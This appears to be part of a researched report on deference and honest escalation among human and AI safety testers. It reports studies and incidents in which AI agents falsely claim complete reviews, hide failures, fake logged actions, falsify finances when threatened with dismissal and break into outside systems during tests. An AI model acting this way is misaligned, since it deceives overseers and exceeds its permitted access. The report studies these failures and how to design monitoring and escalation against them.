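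The dismissals came within days of the decision. Whatever the reason for them, a company can act on concerns from one group of researchers while other researchers conclude that raising concerns is dangerous.

### What outsiders never hear about

GPT-6.1 Astra is an unusual case because it is a success that became public. Most good decisions about doubtful results leave nothing to report. A tester raises a question, someone repeats the test, and the launch goes ahead a week late. Failures become public because they do damage, and disputes because somebody resigns or talks to a journalist.

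If bad cases are more likely to become public than good ones, the public can get a badly distorted picture. Suppose companies handle 200 doubtful results in a year, 180 of them well and 20 badly. If the public learns of half the bad cases and one in 30 of the good ones, it hears of ten bad cases and six good ones. Companies would then seem to mishandle more than 60 per cent of doubtful results, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

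Companies select their stories too. Anthropic mentioned its delayed training run when a reporter asked about its employees' fears, and it had an incentive to choose an example that made it look careful. Uneven disclosure also skews comparisons between companies. Most of the cases here come from OpenAI, partly because it published a detailed report and its staff talk to the press. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, told The New York Times that the trouble was in some sense specific to OpenAI, but that other companies were not much better.

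The public record also omits failures that nobody discovers, which biases it in the companies' favour. OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face only a week after the event. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role came on 19 July, because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. If they had not, the on-call decision of 27 June might still look like a correct judgment that a noisy test was harmless. When OpenAI later reviewed its records, it found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

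## Do AI systems that audit or supervise also defer?

People can't read every log that a company's tests produce, so AI models now do much of the grading. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, call such AI judges the "operational backbone" of safety benchmarks and deployment pipelines. A model that reads the logs of the hacking test and reports to a person is in the tester's position, while a model that combines reports from several other AI agents into one conclusion is in the superior's position. Companies could use these models to check their human staff if the models deferred less readily than people do, but a model that defers as readily adds another step at which a doubt can be lost.

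### An AI auditor under challenge

Wang put language models in much the same position as the auditors in Lord and DeZoort's experiment. Each model played a senior associate, an auditor who works under a partner, and checked the accounts of a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for bills its customers might never pay, but the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. The model read management's explanation, sometimes with three supporting documents, and gave its own estimate.

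The model then received a message that the partner, another senior associate, a reviewer from a different firm or the client's finance chief had reviewed the estimate and considered it too high or too low. The message stated that no further information was available and asked the model to reconsider, so it gave no reason to change the estimate. Wang ran six such cases on twelve combinations of model and reasoning effort, and analysed 9,050 replies.

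Before the challenge, the models behaved much as auditing standards require. With only management's explanation, their average estimates were at least 83 per cent of the way from management's figure to the audit team's. Supporting documents brought the estimate significantly closer to management's figure in nearly every setting. A neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate changed it very little in ten settings.

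Compared with that neutral request, the partner's challenge moved the average estimate significantly in nine of the twelve settings. The peer and the outside reviewer each did so in seven, although the peer's count falls to three after a correction for testing twelve settings at once. The finance chief had much less influence. When he called the estimate too high, a claim that favoured his company, none of the GPT-6 models lowered it in any trial, nor did Claude Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5.

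The table gives the share of trials in which the estimate changed, for six of the twelve settings.

| Model | Partner says too high | Partner says too low | Finance chief says too high | Finance chief says too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17% | 94% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% | 100% | 42% | 33% |
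| Gemma 4 with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% |

The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 revised their estimates almost only towards caution. They often raised an estimate that the partner called too low, but usually kept one that the partner called too high. Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and one Qwen setting revised their estimates in whichever direction the partner suggested. A model's size and reasoning effort didn't predict which pattern it followed, and Opus and Sonnet differed even though they come from the same company.

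A superior who wants a launch would tell an AI tester that its estimate of the danger is too high. If the audit results carried over to safety testing, Opus 5.5 would usually keep its estimate and Sonnet 5.5 would usually lower it. In the audits, Sonnet cut its estimate by an average of 20 per cent of the gap between the two figures, or about $220,000 in the unpaid bills case.

The cautious models also revised their estimates without a reason, usually returning to about the audit team's figure. The GPT-6 models had started there unless they had seen supporting documents, so most of their larger increases must have reversed a reduction they had made because of those documents. A partner's opinion, given without reasons, outweighed a signed agreement. With the losses used earlier, overestimating a danger usually leads to a smaller loss than underestimating it. But Wang warns that if reviewers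 only ever ask whether an estimate is too low, they will push such models towards needless caution.

The outside reviewer moved the estimates about as much as the peer did, and in most settings more than the finance chief. Wang concludes that the models respond more to whether a person has a stake in the answer than to whether the person belongs to the firm. But an audit partner also has a stake, because the client pays the partner's firm, and most models still deferred to the partner. An AI company executive who needs a launch by Friday may have as much at stake as a finance chief and as much authority within the hierarchy as a partner.

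Much of this influence was not visible in the written record. When a model revised its estimate, it usually justified the new figure by deriving it afresh from the case materials, and it mentioned the challenger in only a minority of cases. To a superior reading that explanation, it would look like an independent analysis that agreed with him. As calculated earlier, a copied review adds little protection, and here the reader couldn't tell that the review was copied.

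### What makes an AI auditor escalate

Some messages also contained a career hint. The partner mentioned that promotions were coming up and that the model was the front runner, or the finance chief mentioned that his company would soon be recruiting. Wang compared these hints with harmless remarks of the same length, such as that a meeting had moved to Thursday. The hints never made the models yield more. On average, they reduced yielding by 5.8 per cent of the gap and raised the share of trials in which the model newly chose to escalate by 41 percentage points.

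Praise may partly explain the drop in yielding, since both hints flattered the model. An earlier harmless remark that happened to praise the working papers also reduced yielding, and the hints reduced it significantly more than that remark in only four settings. The rise in escalation is harder to attribute to praise. After the finance chief's hint, Opus 5.5 escalated in 97 per cent of trials, and in one reply it called the remark "a self-interest threat to my independence".

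Without a hint, the models seldom escalated. After a bare challenge from the partner, GPT-6 Astra escalated in 33 per cent of trials, and no other setting did so in more than 17 per cent. Sonnet 5.5 changed its estimate in most of these trials but escalated in 4 per cent. So the models treated something like a bribe as a reason to escalate, but an unexplained disagreement as an ordinary reason to revise their estimates. Unexplained disagreement is the more likely problem in AI testing, because few superiors would offer a model a promotion, but many might say they aren't worried about three doubtful failures.

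Escalation was also a weaker check than it could have been, because the instructions defined it as raising the matter with the engagement manager or partner, and the partner was often the person applying the pressure. Some GPT-6 replies proposed going to another partner or seeking a firm-level consultation instead.

### When the marker knows what depends on the verdict

A superior can influence an AI marker without challenging its verdict. Gupta and colleagues had three models label the same 1,520 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe in every run. In some runs, they added one sentence to the instructions, telling the models either that low scores would lead to the chatbot's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

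Verdicts on borderline answers changed the most in response to this sentence. On one benchmark, a version of DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1 per cent of these answers unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3 per cent when told that a good score would lead to release. The prospect of millions of users should have made it stricter. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 judgments, so a superior who checked the reasoning would probably have missed the effect.

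That was the largest drop. The other drops for borderline answers on the same benchmark ranged from 2 to 7 points. All three markers are older models. The researchers count 58 of their 72 comparisons as lenient, but some of those 58 showed no change.

The choice of examples can also bias a marker. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model marked answers to questions about videos after seeing a few that had already been marked. When the examples leaned towards acceptance, it accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. Examples that leaned equally towards rejection had no such effect. Marking answers about videos is very different from marking hacking logs, but a superior who chose mostly harmless logs as examples might raise a model's pass rate without stating any view about it.

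### An AI system as the superior

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI agents do with material from their subordinates. The researchers built a benchmark, RI-Bench, from the records of three institutions and gave eight models the senior roles. The models chaired paper selection for a research conference, ruled on US Supreme Court cases, and wrote reports for UK parliamentary committees.

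In the court cases, the researchers changed one fact in a lawyer's argument, such as what the lower court had decided, and left the correct version in the case record. Only 2.9 per cent of the rulings repeated the false version, though the models may have remembered the cases instead of checking the record. When the instructions gave only the role and the task, just 9 per cent of rulings pointed out that the lawyer was wrong. The rest mostly stated the correct fact without comment. An AI supervisor that silently corrected a tester's figure would produce a more accurate report, but nobody would learn that the tester's other figures needed checking.

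The models did worse when they had to judge the quality of an argument. At the conference, an AI area chair read a paper, its four reviews and the authors' reply, and made a recommendation. An AI programme chair then read all this and decided. In the main test, three vague reviews opposed the real conference's decision and one detailed review supported it. The programme chair sided with the vague majority in 20 per cent of decisions when Claude Opus 5 played the role and in 71 per cent when GLM-5.3 did. The average was 48 per cent.

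These figures overstate deference, because the real conference may have been wrong about some papers. Agents that saw only the paper disagreed with the real decision 31 per cent of the time, so the vague reviews added about 17 points to the average. They added nothing to Opus 5's rate and 47 points to GLM-5.3's. In a smaller test with four models, agents followed a two-to-one majority in 28 per cent of decisions and a four-to-one majority in 62 per cent.

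The programme chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. Even when the researchers told it to override any recommendation that merely counted votes, it disagreed in only 48 of 939. The same model played both chairs and read the same documents, so they could have agreed without one copying the other. Either way, a company that used one model as both tester and reviewer would get very little from the second check. Using several models doesn't guarantee independence either. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment by Hu and Qu in which misleading cues from peers led a panel of AI safety judges, deciding by majority, to flag every harmless item.

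The parliamentary task most resembles a tester's report. The researchers took one claim from each of two witnesses and added two caveats to each claim, such as a small sample or a limited period. When the AI chair cited one of these claims, it dropped both caveats in 20 per cent (Opus 5) to 65 per cent (GLM-5.3-Flash) of cases. This is the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described. At the average rate of 47 per cent, only about 15 per cent of claims would still have a caveat after three successive summaries (0.53³).

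The exact rates depend on who labels the reports. Three people who labelled a sample put the share of cited claims without caveats at from 14 to 85 per cent, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a real caveat would disappear.

Xie and colleagues then repeated the tests with a short list of duties in the instructions. The conference chairs were to weigh arguments instead of counting votes, and the committee chair was to separate uncertain evidence from established findings. On average, the chairs followed the vague majority 28 per cent of the time, down from 48 per cent, and the loss of caveats fell from 47 to 33 per cent. The share of rulings that corrected the lawyer rose from 9 to 25 per cent. Opus 5 hardly changed on the first two measures, and one Qwen model lost caveats as often as before.

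The list also made some chairs more willing to reject majorities in general, including good ones. In a control test, three detailed reviews supported the real decision and one vague review opposed it. The chairs followed the majority 99 per cent of the time without the list, but only 91 per cent with it. An AI supervisor told to be independent could similarly overrule a tester who was right.

### Asking for help

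A tester has to notice a gap before she can escalate it. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI agents notice what they don't know. They removed or muddled three to five facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick they must be. The agent could ask a simulated person for help, who answered only questions about a missing fact.

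Given all the facts and three attempts, the four models tested completed 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they completed 4 to 24 per cent. The scoring is strict, because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41 per cent of the time. But the models were well short of 80 per cent. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex 14 per cent.

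The OpenAI models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45 per cent of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This resembles the employee silence that researchers find in offices, except that nobody had discouraged the model from asking. Companies have since released stronger models, which may ask more readily.

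Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for one that didn't, and got a bonus for the share of gaps it found. The model got better at asking questions and completing tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. Without the bonus, a question is worth asking only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of addressing a gap (0.1/0.4). That may suit database work, but a safety tester should often escalate when the chance is far lower. To lower the threshold to 0.5 per cent, as in the earlier example, the penalty would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.0015 points.

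### Claiming work that the agent skipped

AI agents can also sign off prematurely. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a set of long reviews, including a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether payment software was ready for release. They then compared each agent's report with a record of the files it had opened.

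In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In four out of five of those incomplete reviews, the agent misled the reader, either by claiming to have covered everything or by not mentioning the gap. Of the 988 reports with no admitted gap, only 366 (37 per cent) came from agents that had looked at every file, so a superior would have had little reason to trust such a report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the faults the researchers had planted, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32 per cent.

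Nobody had put these agents under pressure, and their instructions asked them to report how they had scoped the review. But the researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower for short reviews.

Letting an agent delegate to subagents increased how much it read but didn't make its report more honest. When Smyth and colleagues required delegation, 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, didn't disclose that they were incomplete. They also quote a system card in which Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

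They suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, since a convincing report is easier to check than the work behind it. OpenAI blamed such rewards for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and began training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

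Obstacles and threats can also lead agents to misreport. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents simple tasks with problems such as missing files, and found that each agent sometimes concealed a failure from the person it worked for. In an experiment in *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a model managed a company's finances and reported to its board. The model was told it would be dismissed if losses continued, and in some runs it falsified the results. The experiment covered only four models with five runs each, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

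*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes a subtler distortion that matters more for ambiguous results. A model wrote up statistical results for someone who wanted a significant finding. When the study was too small to settle the question, the model overstated how strongly the data ruled out an effect. An AI tester that made the same mistake could turn three successes in 20 runs into a firm statement that the tested model is below the threshold. The model's tone shifted more widely than the facts it reported, and pressure had almost no effect on either when the data contained an obvious confounding factor.

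A superior can guard against some of this by checking the log of an agent's actions, as Smyth and colleagues did. But they also cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained clear evidence of faked actions. The agents in that incident expected an automated scorer to read their logs.

### Why would a model give in?

Wang infers that any influence on a language model must be informational (it treats an opinion as evidence) rather than normative (it conforms to gain approval or avoid punishment), because a model has no salary or promotion to lose. This fits the finding that most models discounted the finance chief's opinion, which is weaker evidence because he has a stake in the answer.

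Training could still produce something like normative influence. Wang cites Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that the human preferences used to train AI assistants favor responses that agree with the user. A model trained this way might yield because yielding earned approval, even when the opinion it yields to carries no information. Wang's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. RI-Bench can't show that rank matters either, because it doesn't test the same agent on the same material when the agent is nobody's superior.

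The models may also have handled the client's job offer well because accountants have written so much about such offers. Their professional code lists employment with a client as a threat to independence, and the models used the code's vocabulary. AI testing has no comparable code, so a model has less to draw on when a superior tells it how to read an ambiguous log. Wang's audit cases also had no correct answer, so they can't show how much accuracy the models lost. Each case included only one challenge, so they also can't show what the models would do if the partner insisted.

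A company that uses AI testers can measure their deference without relying on audit simulations. It can give the same logs to several fresh copies of a model and tell only half of them what the superior thinks. If judgments differ more between the two halves than within each half, the gap measures the superior's influence. The uninformed half also provides a reading without that influence. A company can't do this with a human tester, because she can't forget what her superior said. Wang recommends this kind of pressure test before a company starts using a model and after every update, because the new version may respond differently.

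## Which internal rules make honest escalation more likely?

A tester with nine successes and three doubtful failures normally has to persuade someone that her doubts matter. Under a precautionary default she doesn't have to, because the company assumes the threshold has been reached until testing rules that out.

### Safeguards without a finding of danger

Anthropic applied such a rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the policy then in force required stronger protections, known as ASL-3, for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

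Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had examined. Anthropic switched the protections on before it had determined whether the model needed them, and kept testing. It noted that such assessments take longer as models approach a capability threshold.

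A precautionary default reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. Suppose the model's true success rate is 30 per cent in the invented hacking test, which has 20 runs and a threshold of 25 per cent. If the tester must prove that the model is above the threshold, she needs at least nine successes and will get them only 11 times in 100. Under a precautionary default, the model is exempt from the safeguards only if it succeeds at most once, which happens less than once in 100 tests.

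The rule also produces false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would trigger the safeguards 61 per cent of the time after 20 runs, but only 2 per cent of the time after 100 runs. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for more testing. If the tester had to prove that the model was dangerous, developers would have a reason to stop at 20 runs.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online, "High" in biology and chemistry. In its *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, made the same point in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI described the rating as a precaution it had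 chosen to take, whereas Anthropic's policy required one. A tester can rely less on a precaution if her superiors are free to skip it.

The clearest case so far is OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in the model. It had decided this the night before, after a few days of evaluations. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release, so the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It did not conclude that the model was Critical until 1 September, more than three weeks after it acted.

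Under such a rule, people who want to avoid safeguards have a motive to read the evidence leniently, since they only need to say that they have ruled the threshold out. The motive is stronger when safeguards cost more. Suppose safeguards cost 15 and prevent 90 per cent of the harm. With the losses assumed earlier for the company (1,000 for a missed hazard and 100 for blocking a safe model), using them is the best choice whenever the probability that the model is unsafe lies between about 1.7 and 42.5 per cent. An executive who doubts the danger loses only 15 by agreeing to them. If the only alternative to release is to block the model, he loses 100 and will argue harder.

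Anthropic had started preparing safeguards before it knew whether its next model would need them, which made it easier to admit uncertainty about Opus 4. It had less of a fallback in February 2026, when it relied mainly on the staff survey to place Opus 4.6 below the threshold for automated research. The staff may have been right, so this doesn't prove that the judgment was lenient. But a company can guard against lenient judgments by writing down beforehand what result would rule out a threshold, such as "at most one success in 20 runs". Anyone who wants a more convenient answer then has to change the number where colleagues can see it.

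A precautionary default can also end the inquiry too early. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats the reasoning for ChatGPT agent almost word for word. Once the safeguards are on, nobody has an urgent reason to find out whether the model needs them, and duties that depend on an actual finding may never take effect. A reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment because it had only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached the threshold. A deadline for the final assessment would stop companies from leaving the threshold question open.

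### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue in June 2026, and about two weeks later agents from such tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since changed what responders must establish before a run may continue.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes AI monitors that read the agents' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Responders may end the experiment immediately. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive". It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

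A responder who follows this rule doesn't need to convince a superior that the danger is real, or even believe it herself. She can give the time limit as her reason for interrupting, which should make it easier to stop a colleague's experiment at three in the morning.

The rule is narrower than it first seemed. OpenAI described it to reporters on 18 August, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that staff would have to pause a run immediately if they couldn't clear an alert. Eight days later, OpenAI's blog post limited the requirement to the most severe alerts, so whether a run must be paused depends heavily on who grades the alert. The 30-minute rule applies to the system that monitors agents' reasoning, but the June alert came from a network security tool and the May warning came from a team of people. OpenAI was still working out which other signals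 would require escalation. It is therefore uncertain whether the published rule would have stopped the June test.

Honest escalation also depends on responders being willing to pause work for alerts that may turn out to be false. Suppose they receive 100 severe alerts a year, two of them real, and can clear 70 of the false ones within half an hour. They then pause work for the other 30, 28 times needlessly. If each pause loses computing time worth 2 units, the needless pauses lose 56 units, far less than one missed hazard would. But responders may tire of stopping their colleagues' work. If they start letting work continue after half of the alerts they can't explain, they will on average save 28 units by avoiding needless pauses and miss one real hazard.

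The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 shows how little a right to stop may achieve without a time limit or a default. Workers on the oil rig had the authority to halt any job they thought unsafe, but they had no rule about what to do with a test result they couldn't explain. On the day of the explosion, a test of whether the well was sealed gave contradictory readings, with high pressure in the drill pipe and none in a connected line. Somebody offered a harmless explanation, the "bladder effect", and the supervisors accepted it after a second test. Nobody used the authority to stop, and 11 people died.

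*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) lists stop authority and escalation among the organisational controls that could contain misbehaving agents. It draws on theories from criminology and safety science and reviews 18 incidents, but it describes this as a plausibility check and doesn't test whether any control works. OpenAI has published no figures on how often, or for how long, responders have paused runs under the new rule.

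It also matters who can restart a paused test, because a pause achieves little if the head of the experiment can end it minutes later. OpenAI promised to specify who can approve a restart, and it has reason to, since agents were back on the internet the day after it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Regular safety drills might also help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. It gave NVIDIA the highest mark for escalation procedures, 75 per cent, partly because the company commits to such drills.

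### A route that avoids the launch team

Stop authority helps while a run is in progress. But when a doubtful score appears in a report, everyone who handles the report on its way up may want the launch to go ahead. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has proposed that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence", a model that banks and other large firms use to divide responsibility for risk.

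*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how a company could divide responsibility for risk among three groups. The teams that build and release a model own its risks and manage them day to day. A separate risk function sets standards for those teams, advises them and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. In the invented case, the development team would run the hacking test, the risk function would ask why three failures were doubtful, and an auditor might later compare the report with the logs.

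Schuett makes a fuller case for the auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He argues that they could find weak practices, give the board a more accurate picture of risk and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warns that they add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise a bad practice.

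An internal audit is better at finding habits than single lapses. Suppose a company produces 200 test reports a year and an auditor compares 20 of them, chosen at random, with the logs. If testers left out an important doubt in 20 of the 200 reports, she has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one case. If they left one out in only two reports, her chance is 19 per cent. She could therefore tell the board that testers routinely leave out important doubts, but she would probably miss the one omission that mattered most. Auditors could improve their odds by choosing reports with scores close to a threshold.

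Few AI companies had committed to this when Stelling and colleagues compared their frameworks. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, with 50 per cent, because it placed its framework under the company's general audit procedures. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 per cent. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero. No company had a central risk function that coordinated all its work on AI risk.

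Companies have adopted parts of the model under other names. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, but only 50 per cent for challenging management, because its leaders can decide without the group. Anthropic was the only company with a clearly described executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that officer makes decisions or challenges them, and someone who approves a release is in a poor position to question it. These scores are based on documents from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy several times.

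Evidence from other industries is mixed. Matthew Ege (2015) found that companies with better internal audit functions had less misconduct by managers, although good management may explain both. In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards said that the three lines of defence in banks had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security", and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money.

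In an experiment, Carolyn Strand Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose (2010) found that a separate reporting line can backfire. They asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud. The auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk to the board's audit committee than when reporting it to management, and they gave the committee lower risk estimates. One plausible reason is that a warning to the board can embarrass managers who still control the auditor's daily work. A tester who can talk to the board but whose team lead writes her appraisal may also understate risks.

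### Formal dissent at two regulators

A dissent channel lets a subordinate who has lost an argument have other people review it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most developed versions. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a Differing Professional Opinion. A panel, usually of three people, reviews it, and the employee can nominate candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. The NRC may publish the file if the employee agrees.

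The NRC also has a lighter procedure, called non-concurrence, for a document that isn't yet final. An employee who won't sign it writes down her objection, a manager responds in writing, and both texts go with the document to the person who approves it. This is close to what an AI tester with a doubtful score needs, because it lets her object without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

Staff rarely use the full procedure, and it seldom leads to a major reversal. Michael Peck, formerly the chief resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion in 2013 arguing that new evidence about nearby faults meant the plant should shut down until its owner showed that key equipment could withstand the stronger shaking. The panel and the managers disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014, but people outside his chain of command did answer his argument in writing.

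In 2016 seven NRC engineers, worried about an electrical flaw in almost all American reactors, bypassed the internal channels and filed a petition as private citizens, using a procedure meant for the public. An internal NRC study of reprisal in 2018 reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed they had suffered for it, and that others kept quiet because they feared the same. These perceptions don't establish how often managers retaliated, but they affect whether employees use a channel, because employees have to decide before they know how their managers will react.

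The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, has a similar process for scientific disputes. The best-known dispute to test this process concerned eteplirsen, a drug for boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which the muscles lack a protein called dystrophin. The main study had 12 patients. In a later set of patients, the average dystrophin level rose from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal after 48 weeks. The drug clearly had an effect, but nobody knew whether such a small increase would help anyone.

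The FDA's reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak, and an advisory committee narrowly agreed. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve the drug anyway. Ellis Unger, one of her senior subordinates, appealed her decision in July 2016. The board that examined the dispute criticised how early and closely Woodcock had been involved in the drug's review. The commissioner, Robert Califf, then deferred to her scientific judgment, and the FDA approved the drug in September on condition that the company run a further trial.

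Unger lost, but he got a hearing within about two months, before the approval took effect. The FDA published the arguments on both sides, so doctors and insurers could read why its own reviewers doubted the drug. The process could not settle a question that the data left open, and the head of the agency deferred to the superior whose decision Unger had disputed. A dissent channel at an AI company that ends with the chief executive could work the same way.

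Pressure on FDA staff was not unusual. In a 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, 18 per cent of drug reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations. In 2006 almost 1,000 FDA scientists answered a questionnaire from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and more than a third said they feared retaliation if they openly voiced concerns about public health. Only about one in six recipients replied, and unhappy people may have been more likely to reply. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the FDA had secretly monitored the computers of a group of its scientists who had criticised its approval of medical devices. The agency said it was looking for leaks of confidential information.

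For AI companies, the main difficulty would be speed. A review at the NRC takes months, and an AI company may have only weeks between the last test and the launch. If the launch goes ahead before the review ends, the tester gets an answer too late to affect it. A shorter procedure could delay the release until the panel replies, with a limit of perhaps a week so that one person can't block a model indefinitely.

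### Certifying for the regulator while working for Boeing

A tester may need protection even when she has a formal role outside the hierarchy. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. These employees apply the FAA's standards, but the company pays and promotes them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS pushed their noses down because of a faulty sensor. According to the House transportation committee's report on the crashes (2020), one of Boeing's certifying employees had asked colleagues in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The question did not lead to a safer design, and he never raised it with the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39 per cent of the certifying employees who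 responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people whom manufacturers choose for this work, and those people may contact FAA staff directly. The law forbids supervisors to interfere with them, for example by berating them, threatening them, or giving them conflicting duties. Supervisors who interfere risk a civil penalty.

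The law did not end the pressure. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of these Boeing employees, and about a third described pressure or a lack of independence. In 2024 an expert panel that the law created reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide who is laid off first.

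AI companies can copy part of this without a new law. They could have someone outside the launch team appoint testers, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them, and let testers speak to the board's safety committee without asking permission. Boeing's experience suggests starting with pay and job security, since a ban on threats did not cover subtler punishments. Unlike most AI testers, though, Boeing's certifying employees could appeal to standards their employer hadn't written.

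### What AI companies promise people who speak up

Stelling and colleagues also compared what the 12 frameworks promise employees who raise concerns. The marks range more widely than on most other questions.

| Company | Mark | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, a route to the board, limits on non-disparagement agreements |
| G42 | 90% | Clear reporting channels, possibility of anonymous reports, prompt follow-up |
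| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels, protection from retaliation, option of anonymity |
| xAI | 75% | Whistleblower protection, including for reports to government about imminent threats |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment against retaliation in the framework |

Most of the others got 10 per cent or less. Stelling and colleagues emphasise that they assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. They also suggest that ambitious promises may be easier to publish for companies further from the frontier, which face less pressure to carry them out.

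A low mark can also mislead. OpenAI's framework got one because the protections were in another document. Yet the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, noted in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its whole whistleblowing policy. Having that policy did not settle the dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026. Both sides can cite a written policy, but outsiders can't tell from it who is right.

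Most of these commitments also have no clear place for ambiguous results, which is a more important gap here. Anthropic's channel, for example, takes reports of possible noncompliance with its policy, and G42's covers security incidents and compliance issues. The tester with three doubtful failures doesn't think anybody has broken a rule. She may decide that a whistleblowing channel is too serious for her concern, or that using it would insult her superior. A company could score well on speak-up culture and still give her nowhere to report the finding. Something like the NRC's non-concurrence procedure would suit her better.

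### Writing the judgment down first

None of these channels helps if the tester has already adopted her superior's view of the evidence, as the auditors did in Wilks's experiment. Recording her own interpretation first is meant to prevent this.

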